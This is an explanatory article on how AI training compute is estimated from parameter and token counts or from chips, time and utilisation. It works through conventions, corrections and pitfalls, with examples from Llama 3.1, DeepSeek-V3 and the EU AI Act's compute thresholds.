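# FLOP Counts, Parameter Counts and Utilisation Figures as Measures of AI Compute

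## What a compute figure counts and what it is used for

In AI, "compute" means computation as a resource, the arithmetic that chips carry out to train and run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. People almost always infer a compute figure, such as "this model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train", rather than count operations as they happen. They work it out either from the size of the model (its parameter count) and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieved.

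Companies use these figures to forecast how long a training run will take and what it will cost, and analysts use them to compare models and hardware. Since 2023 governments have used them too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how a company should estimate its model's training FLOP.

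### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The count doesn't depend on precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The European Commission wants operations counted this way, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, also counts them this way, as its *Estimation* explains.

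FLOP is an amount. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate, and it describes hardware. The two relate as distance does to speed: a rate multiplied by a time gives a total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take the A100, a processor from the chip maker NVIDIA with a top rate of 312 trillion operations per second. Run for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (That assumes the top rate for the whole week, which real training runs do not reach.)

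People often confuse an amount of computation, measured in FLOP, with a rate, measured in FLOP/second. The law firm WilmerHale's blog post *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* summarises the guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. It defines training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second (FLOPs)" that a developer uses to train a model. The "per second" is a mistake, because training compute is a total. The Commission measures it in FLOP and uses FLOP/second only for a chip's peak performance.

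Taken literally, a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP/s would apply to nobody. NVIDIA's H100, the A100's successor, peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so reaching that rate would take about ten billion H100s. WilmerHale's error probably did little harm, since the rest of its summary gives the threshold values and the permitted error margin correctly. The trade publication PYMNTS also put "per second" into its account of the guidelines, and so did an early copy of *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. A later copy has the correct wording.

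Inconsistent spelling causes part of the confusion between totals and rates. NVIDIA writes "FLOPS" for operations per second, while *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the AI developer Cohere, uses "FLOPs" for a total. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, a researcher who publishes training-compute estimates complained that readers often mistook his totals for measures of performance. He thought the abbreviation was only partly to blame, and that many readers did not understand what he was measuring. Heim and Koessler avoid the ambiguity in writing by using "FLOP" for the amount and "FLOP/s" for the rate.

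The legal duty at issue can also depend on the unit. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model and a separate reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain capacity in operations per second. A company could own such a cluster without having trained anything on it.

### Why a multiply-add counts as two

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a parameter and adding the product to a running sum. Chips can do both with a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which can arguably be counted as one operation or two.

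Training-compute figures normally count a multiply-add as two operations because chip makers do. In *A100: 312 TMAC/s or 312 TFLOP/s*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked what the A100's 312 trillion operations per second consisted of, and was told 156 trillion multiplications plus 156 trillion additions. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adopts the convention for this reason. Dividing a model's workload by the chip's speed gives a time, but the result is wrong by a factor of two if the two figures follow different conventions.

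Some software, such as fvcore, a library that counts the operations in a neural network, treats a fused multiply-add as one flop instead of the usual two. The tool documented in AIcrowd's *FLOP counting model* does the same. Under this rule, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × k × n flops, half the usual count. An engineer whose tool reports 5 × 10²² flops this way may therefore have a model at 10²³ by the usual count, the level at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. The fvcore documentation states that "Flop is not a well-defined concept", which is fair, at least for a count reported without its convention.

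### Training and running a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called an architecture. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Training starts with pretraining, usually the longest stage. Software repeatedly runs text from a large body of data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each round has a forward pass, which produces the predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. Epoch AI puts the forward pass at about two operations per parameter per token (one multiplication and one addition) and the backward pass at twice that, which gives the common rule of thumb of six operations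 per parameter per training token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the count includes only these active parameters.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model uses what it has learned. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that people or automatic checks score highly. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. It needs only forward passes, so each token takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as in training, but the total grows for as long as people use the model.

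How much of this a "training compute" figure includes depends on who is counting. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining. They argue that the measured relations between compute and performance describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning uses little compute by comparison. In 2024 they put it at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study co-written by Heim for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that newer techniques have blurred the boundaries between the stages. It adds that, of the companies with models specialised in reasoning, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared details of how it trained them or divided up its compute.

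The European Commission counts post-training compute toward its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It also counts the inference that produces synthetic training data if the data stay private, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column of its database. Two people can therefore report different totals for the same model without either being wrong.

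### Three totals in chip-days

A number like 10²⁵ is easier to picture as the time one chip would need to perform that many operations. The H100 is a reasonable choice because, by Epoch AI's count, H100s supplied most of the training compute for the notable models in Epoch AI's database, though newer chips are faster. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the faster version of the H100, but a footnote halves this figure for work without "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Training does not normally use this mode, and the European Commission works with the lower figure, 989 trillion.

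No large run achieves the full rate. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. At 40%, one H100 gets through this much in a day:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 86,400 s ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

| Training compute | H100-days at 40% utilisation | One H100 working alone | H100s needed to finish in about 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2,900 | 8 years | 100 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 800 years | 10,000 |
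| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 8,000 years | 100,000 |

At 30% utilisation the middle row becomes 390,000 chip-days, and at 50% it becomes 234,000. Anyone who overlooks the footnote in the datasheet and starts from 1,979 trillion will get half the right number of chip-days. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. An H100 running at its full 16-bit rate would do almost exactly one petaflop/s-day per day.

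The Commission's guidelines include anonymised real cases from the lower end of the compute range. One language model has about a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller model took nearly nine times the compute of the larger one, so a parameter count on its own is a poor guide to how much compute was used to train a model.

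### Prediction, audit and accountability

A compute prediction is an estimate made before a training run or without access to its records. Suppose a team plans to train a model with 240 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run needs 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 67 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If utilisation is 30%, it takes 90 days. The team needs an estimate good enough to reserve chips and money, and can correct it during the run.

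Outsiders' estimates are predictions too, even when the training run ended years ago. Epoch AI estimated the compute behind one version of ImageGPT, an image model, from a single published remark that training took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100. It assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation and arrived at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch attaches a confidence label to each estimate. "Confident" means that Epoch is 90% confident the true value lies within a factor of three of the estimate. For "Speculative", the factor is about 31. Epoch gives this label to its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, for which it had to rely on second-hand reports.

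An audit is an independent check of a figure against evidence. An auditor of the 2.3 × 10²⁵ run would want the job logs or the cloud provider's bill, which should show about 16 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Erben and colleagues write that one way to verify a declared figure is to check that the chip-based and parameter-based methods agree. They also note that compute providers might be able to confirm usage without seeing a developer's proprietary information. If the bill showed 25 million hours, the auditor would have to explain the other nine million, which could be failed runs, poor utilisation or training that the company left out.

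Accountability is the duty of an identified party to answer for a figure or a model, with consequences for failure. Under the AI Act, the company that places a model on the EU market must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notification gives the amount in FLOP, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. The Commission may fine a company that fails to notify; WilmerHale puts the maximum fine for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The company is accountable for its figure even if nobody has audited it, whereas no one is legally answerable for an outside analyst's figure, even a very accurate one.

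Regulators chose compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model does. They also chose it because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, although Erben and colleagues find that this link has weakened and the European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy".

The same number often appears in all three settings. A planner's spreadsheet, an auditor's report and a notification to the Commission could all give 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a reader could not tell from the number alone how it was obtained. The planner works from a design and a guess at utilisation, and the auditor from logs or bills. The notifying company uses its own best judgement, which the Commission allows to be off by 30%, so the true value could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission also expects companies to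 make their first estimate before the main pretraining run starts, so a notified figure may be an unaudited prediction.

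## Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

A company that estimates its compute before the main run has no chip logs to work from. It does know how large the model will be and roughly how much text it will train on, and for most language models those two numbers are enough. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the total in FLOP, the rule is

C ≈ 6ND

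Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Outsiders can use it whenever a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate is within about 7% of a more detailed count. Using the wrong parameter count for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 can put the estimate off by a factor of 18.

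### Where the six comes from

Most of a transformer's parameters are in large matrices. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer multiplies that vector by its matrices. Each parameter in a matrix is used in one multiply-add per token, which counts as two operations, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and has two jobs at every matrix:

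- It works out how the error would change if each parameter changed, which is the information training needs to adjust them. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter.
- It works out how the error would change if each number in the matrix's input changed. That input came from the layer before, and the calculation can't continue to earlier layers without it. This takes another multiplication and addition per parameter.

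The backward pass therefore costs 4N per token and the two passes together 6N. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on model design, charges operations in just this way: two forward, two for the input's gradient and two for the parameters' gradient. (A gradient is the set of these "how would the error change" values.)

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

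*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) gives the same figure, but Meta probably used the same rule, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

The rule omits the non-linear functions between matrices and the steps that rescale each vector, which Kaplan and colleagues left out because they take far fewer operations than the matrix products. It also omits the parameter update, which takes perhaps a dozen operations per parameter, once per batch. By comparison, the forward and backward passes take nearly 100 million operations per parameter on a batch of 16 million tokens, the size Meta's batches reached.

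D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. One anonymised model in the European Commission's guidelines has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the total compute is 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the dataset's size as D would give less than a hundredth of that total.

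The derivation assumes that every parameter takes part exactly once per token, in both the forward and backward passes, and that all the arithmetic involves a parameter. Each case below breaks one of these assumptions.

### Attention and long contexts

Attention lets a transformer use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens in its context (the text it can draw on) and uses the resulting scores to form a weighted sum of their values. N includes the parameters that produce these vectors, but it does not account for the comparison and the weighted sum, which multiply computed vectors by one another and use no parameters.

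Comparing one query with one key takes a multiplication and an addition for each number in the vectors. If "width" is the length of the vector that represents a token, that comes to 2 × context length × width operations per layer. The weighted sum costs the same again, so the forward cost per token is

4 × layers × context length × width

In a model that predicts the next token, causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The number of tokens attended to therefore grows from one at the start of the text to the full context length at the end, so masking roughly halves the average attention compute per token, to 2 × layers × context length × width.

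Researchers disagree on whether to halve this term. Kaplan and colleagues use a factor of two. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of scaling laws, uses a factor of four, as does the operation-by-operation count for Llama 3 in *LIMINAL* (2025), a paper on the speed of language models. Two careful counts of the same model can therefore differ by a factor of two in this term.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,192 tokens, the forward pass uses about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token for attention and 8.1 × 10¹¹ for the parameters, so attention adds about 4%. The backward pass uses twice as many operations as the forward pass for both, so the ratio is the same for training as a whole. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the attention term is sixteen times larger and adds about 67%.

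The smaller models in the same family feel it more. The percentages below use the halved count and the dimensions that Meta published.

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention adds at 8,192 tokens | Attention adds at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 13% | 215% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 8% | 123% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 4% | 67% |

The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width, while attention work grows in proportion to the width. For the standard transformer shape in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, N is 12 × layers × width², and the ratio of attention to parameter work simplifies to context length ÷ (12 × width). They mostly trained with contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they could ignore attention for any model whose width was well above 85. The Commission's guidelines use the same test but compare a twelfth of the context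 length with the number of parameters instead of the width. At a context of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,900, and every language model has more parameters than that. The rule would therefore ignore attention even for the 8B model in the table, and miss two thirds of the work.

Developers do most of their training on short texts. Meta trained at up to 8,192 tokens for most of the run, then lengthened the context in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens. Erben and colleagues assumed that about 5% of the training was at 131,000 tokens. They compared the rule's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which is about 7% higher. The percentages above give almost the same answer. If 95% of the tokens need 4% more compute than the rule predicts and 5% need 67% more, the total is about 7% higher.

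Even that probably overstates the compute for attention a little, since the earlier stages used shorter contexts and Meta blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence. However, Meta's paper can also be read to mean that the 800 billion tokens came on top of the 15.6 trillion, which would bring the total to about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None of this changes which side of a legal threshold the model is on. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple rule in most scenarios, and a more detailed formula if training moves mainly to texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

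Some newer designs need a different correction because they mix several kinds of layer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts operations component by component. One of these layers, Mamba-2, replaces attention and uses an amount of compute per token that doesn't grow with the length of the text.

### Active and total parameters

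In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic on that token, so N in the rule must be the number of active parameters.

DeepSeek-AI (2024), in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The two parameter counts lead to very different results:

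- Active: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Total: 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The lower figure is a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the higher one is six times the threshold. The lower figure is right because each token goes to only 8 of the 256 selectable experts in a layer. Training adjusted all 671 billion parameters over the whole run, but the average expert worked on only one token in 32.

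We can check the 37 billion figure using the parameter counts in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with about 187 million attention parameters. In addition, 58 of the layers have 257 experts of 44 million parameters each, of which 256 are selectable and one processes every token. Each token uses nine experts, or 396 million parameters, and the three layers without experts have an ordinary block of the same size. The 61 layers therefore contribute 583 million parameters each, or 35.6 billion in all. The routers add 0.1 billion and the output layer 0.9 billion, for a total of 36.6 billion.

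Attention and output-layer parameters count in full toward the active total because every token passes through them. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) defines active parameters in the same way and scales down only the experts. Scaling down the whole parameter count by the share of experts in use would give about 23 billion for DeepSeek-V3, well below the true figure.

Attention also takes a larger share of the compute when a model has few active parameters. DeepSeek trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, half the length Meta used, but attention still adds about 14% by the halved count, bringing the total to roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then extended the context to 32,000 and later 128,000 tokens, in two phases that together used about 126 billion tokens. These phases used less than 1% as many tokens as the main run but 4.5% as many chip-hours, probably in large part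 because the sequences were longer. DeepSeek also trained the model with a module that predicts one token further ahead, which adds a little more compute. The 37 billion active parameters don't include this module because DeepSeek discards it when the model runs.

Outsiders depend on the developer to publish the active parameter count. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of models on Hugging Face, takes what information it can from each model's page and adds a correction for the router's computation. In DeepSeek-V3, the routers hold only about 0.3% of the active parameters, so leaving them out causes a far smaller error than mistaking the total count for the active count.

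### Embeddings, and a dispute about how large models should be

A transformer begins with an embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic, so these parameters add to the model's size but barely to its compute. The output layer has the same dimensions and turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. This is a full matrix multiplication, so it takes the usual two operations per parameter in the forward pass. Some models use a single table for both purposes.

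How one counts these tables hardly matters for large models. In Llama 3.1 405B, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the model. The share is about 6.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. It can be more than half in the very small models that researchers train for experiments, and the way of counting caused problems in those experiments.

Kaplan and colleagues had studied how to divide a larger compute budget, C, between a larger model and more data, and found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at 0.50 in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times the data, while one following Hoffmann would increase both tenfold. Developers had followed Kaplan's advice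 for the two years in between, so if Hoffmann was right, they had built models too large for their data.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out embeddings, and with them the compute of the output layer, while Hoffmann's counted everything. Kaplan's team also used small models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's formula for a model's error without embedding parameters and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. The exponent for optimal model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, although the underlying formula implies about 0.50. They then trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out.

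Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's procedure on two datasets and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs.

| Setup (each row keeps the changes above it) | Exponent on the two datasets |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 and 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 and 0.71 |
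| Shorten the warm-up, during which the size of the training steps rises | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Match the later decay in step size to each run's length | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size (constant step size after warm-up) | 0.52 and 0.50 |

Pearce and Song call the counting error the primary cause, while in Porian and colleagues' runs it accounts for a little under half of the fall. The results differ partly because the two papers set out to explain different exponents from Kaplan's paper. Pearce and Song explain the exponent of 0.73, which is adjusted for batch size, while Porian and colleagues start from the raw exponent of 0.88 and so have more to account for. Both papers reject the explanation from Hoffmann's team, that Kaplan's runs did not lower the size of the training steps on a schedule suited to each run.

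Porian and colleagues found that leaving out the output layer understates compute by roughly 10% for their larger models and 90% for the smallest. Their own parameter count, which includes the output layer but not the input table, matches the arithmetic most closely. Pearce and Song recommend the total parameter count, which is easier to look up and is exact for models that use one table for both input and output. The choice seems to matter little for Hoffmann's results. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues reran the analysis with different parameter counts and got much the same answers (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025).

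### Frozen and reused parameters

Low-rank fine-tuning freezes a trained model's original parameters and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. Each frozen parameter still requires two operations per token in the forward pass. It requires two more in the backward pass, because gradients must pass through the frozen matrices to reach new parameters in earlier layers. Fine-tuning skips only the two operations that would compute the frozen parameter's own gradient, so each frozen parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six.

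Take a frozen model of 70 billion parameters with 100 million new ones, fine-tuned on a billion tokens:

| Parameters used for N | Result |
|---|---|
| New parameters only, times six | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Frozen parameters times four, new ones times six | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| All parameters, times six | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The mistake in the first row is easy to make because papers often define N as the number of *trainable* parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, defines it this way. The definition works for models trained from scratch, where every parameter is trainable, but here it gives a result more than 400 times too low. *Hugging Carbon* uses the same definition but has a separate estimate for this kind of fine-tuning.

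Freezing also occurs in larger projects. When Meta trained Llama 3 to process images, it trained an image component and connecting layers but left the language model's parameters unchanged, though the language model still had to process the text. The saving depends on where the trainable parameters are. If they are all in the last layer, the backward pass can stop there, and the frozen part requires little more than two operations per parameter.

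Reusing parameters has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times, and each pass takes as much compute as a pass through new layers would. If a block of one billion parameters runs eight times per token, training takes as much compute as it would for an ordinary model with eight billion parameters, but 6ND with N set to one billion gives an eighth of that amount. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models of this type, called Universal Transformers, for comparison.

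Erben and colleagues point to an older and more extreme case, the convolutional networks used for images, which slide a small filter across the whole picture. A nine-parameter filter moving one pixel at a time over a 224 × 224 pixel image uses each parameter about 50,000 times, so compute depends on image size as much as on model size.

### Generated attempts in reinforcement learning

In pretraining the text already exists, whereas in reinforcement learning the model first has to write the attempts at a task that training then uses. Each token it writes takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations. If the model writes G tokens and then trains on D of them, the total is

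C ≈ 6ND + 2NG

When training uses every attempt, G equals D and the total is 8ND, a third more than the 6ND rule gives. The gap widens when the developer discards some attempts.

Meta's post-training of Llama 3 gives an idea of the proportions, although Meta chose simpler methods than full reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the current model typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and a second model, the reward model, picked the best one for training. If the answers are similar in length, each token Meta kept took 20N to 60N operations to produce and 6N to train on. The total is between 4 and 11 times the estimate from trained tokens alone, before adding the reward model's work. The Commission's rule that developers must count discarded synthetic samples closes much of this gap in principle.

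The effect of this on a model's total depends on the size of the stage. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of the 2,788,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reports, or about 0.2%, so even a large error there would barely change the total. If a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, the missing term could be a substantial part of the total. The attempts can also run to many thousands of tokens, which again makes attention compute significant. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated, and a published dataset size doesn't include that.

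### Parameter counts on their own

People often describe a model by its parameter count alone. Until about 2021, parameter count was a tolerable guide to compute, because developers trained models of very different sizes on similar amounts of text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) provides the figures for the three older models below, and *UberWeb* provides those for the three smallest.

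| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
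| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 9,000 | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took slightly more compute to train. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took 17% more compute. Llama 3.1 405B has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but took about 120 times the compute.

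Developers train small models for so long because a small model uses less compute for every token it later produces. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives this as the reason for training the smaller Llamas well past the point that makes the best use of training compute. With the same compute for inference, they perform better than models trained only to that point.

Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on "a large amount of data". The recital predates much of this shift and doesn't specify whether the billion refers to active or total parameters. It also doesn't quantify the data, though that condition matters as much as the parameter count.

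The European Commission based its indicative criterion of 10²³ FLOP on this, describing the figure as roughly the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the rule, training a model of that size takes 10²³ FLOP at 16.7 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's 19 tokens per parameter, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 900 times less. One billion parameters therefore corresponds to 10²³ FLOP only if "a large amount of data" means the amount that makers of small commercial models were using in about 2025.

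One of the Commission's examples, a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so it meets the compute criterion but has fewer than a billion parameters. Another, the model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, has more than a billion parameters but does not meet the compute criterion. The same is true of an 8-billion-parameter model in *UberWeb*'s list, trained on a trillion tokens, at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

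Even among models of one billion parameters, published estimates range from 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, in the table, to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, in another Commission example. The lower figure comes from a token count and the higher from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation, so part of the gap may reflect the method. The choice of examples also affected the criterion's final value. The Commission proposed a different value in its public consultation, when its reference list included several models below 10²³ FLOP. It then removed those models, on the grounds that universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and changed the value.

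## Estimating compute from chips, time and utilisation

Someone who knows which chips a developer used, and for how long, can estimate training compute without knowing the model's size or its data:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the highest FLOP/s that the chip's maker states. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. In 54 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips perform

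16,384 × (54 × 86,400 s) × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Erben and colleagues recommend this method over the parameter-based one for regulation. It is simple, reveals less about a developer's design, and covers any training technique, since it counts all chip hours, including those spent generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

Utilisation is the hardest factor to determine. The European Commission's guidelines use the same formula and call this factor "GPU utilisation" without defining it. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training.) Engineers use that phrase, or a similar one, for three quantities: the arithmetic the model needs, the arithmetic the chips perform, and the time the chips are busy.

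### Peak rate

Sparse datasheet figures can also inflate compute estimates for chips newer than the H100. NVIDIA's 16-bit rate for the GB200, 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, is for a rack of 72 chips and assumes sparsity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, divides this rate by 72 and then by two to get a usable figure of 2,500 trillion per chip. Skipping the division by two doubles the estimated compute.

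A developer's own figures sometimes show which peak it used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 400 trillion operations per second per chip and 41% utilisation for one setup. That speed is about 40% of the H100's dense peak and about 20% of its sparse peak, so Meta must have used the dense peak.

The peak also depends on the number format a run uses. Halving the bits per number usually doubles the peak, so the H100's dense 8-bit peak is about 1,979 trillion operations per second. This is easy to confuse with its sparse 16-bit peak, which is the same figure.

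Some researchers use the 16-bit peak as a common baseline. *Format-Aware Fusion* does this for 4-bit training and calls the result "BF16 MFU", after the 16-bit format. This figure measures training speed and could in principle exceed 100%.

Even a chip that does nothing but multiply large matrices may fall short of its stated peak. The peak assumes a certain clock speed, and a chip lowers its clock when it reaches its power or temperature limit. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that very large matrix multiplications reach this power limit. It also reports that the time a multiplication takes depends on the values in the matrices, probably because some values draw more power than others. Meta saw its throughput vary by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips' clocks.

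Suppose power limits hold an H100's clock a fifth below the speed the datasheet assumes. The chip's actual peak is then about 790 trillion operations per second, and a run at 40% of the stated peak uses half of what the chip can deliver. The compute estimate doesn't change, because multiplying the stated peak by a utilisation based on that peak gives the rate the chip achieved. The estimate goes wrong only when it combines one peak with a utilisation based on the other.

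### Model and hardware utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations per second that the model mathematically requires, divided by the chips' peak rate. Engineers calculate the numerator by multiplying the run's measured tokens per second by the operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 2.4 trillion operations per training token by the 6N rule, so an H100 at its peak would process 407 tokens per second. At 40% MFU it processes 163, and 16,384 H100s process a batch of 16 million tokens in about six seconds.

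Developers differ on what to include in the operations per token:

- *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 6N plus the attention term, without halving it for masking.
- Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large mixture-of-experts model, omits attention.
- *Format-Aware Fusion* includes attention in full but leaves out the input embedding table. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens, that comes to 57.9 billion operations per token, compared with 48.2 billion by 6N.

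A training speed that works out at 40% MFU by 6N is therefore 48% by the last of these rules.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts the operations that the chips actually perform, including repeated work. Most of the repetition comes from saving memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and in a large model these may not fit in memory, so software can discard them and compute them again when needed. Doing this for the whole model takes an extra forward pass, which raises the count from six to eight operations per parameter per token.

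Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, is the standard example. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, reports that the training run reached 57.8% HFU but 46.2% MFU on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. The chips performed 1.25 times as many operations as the model required, so putting the HFU into the formula would overstate the model's training compute by 25%.

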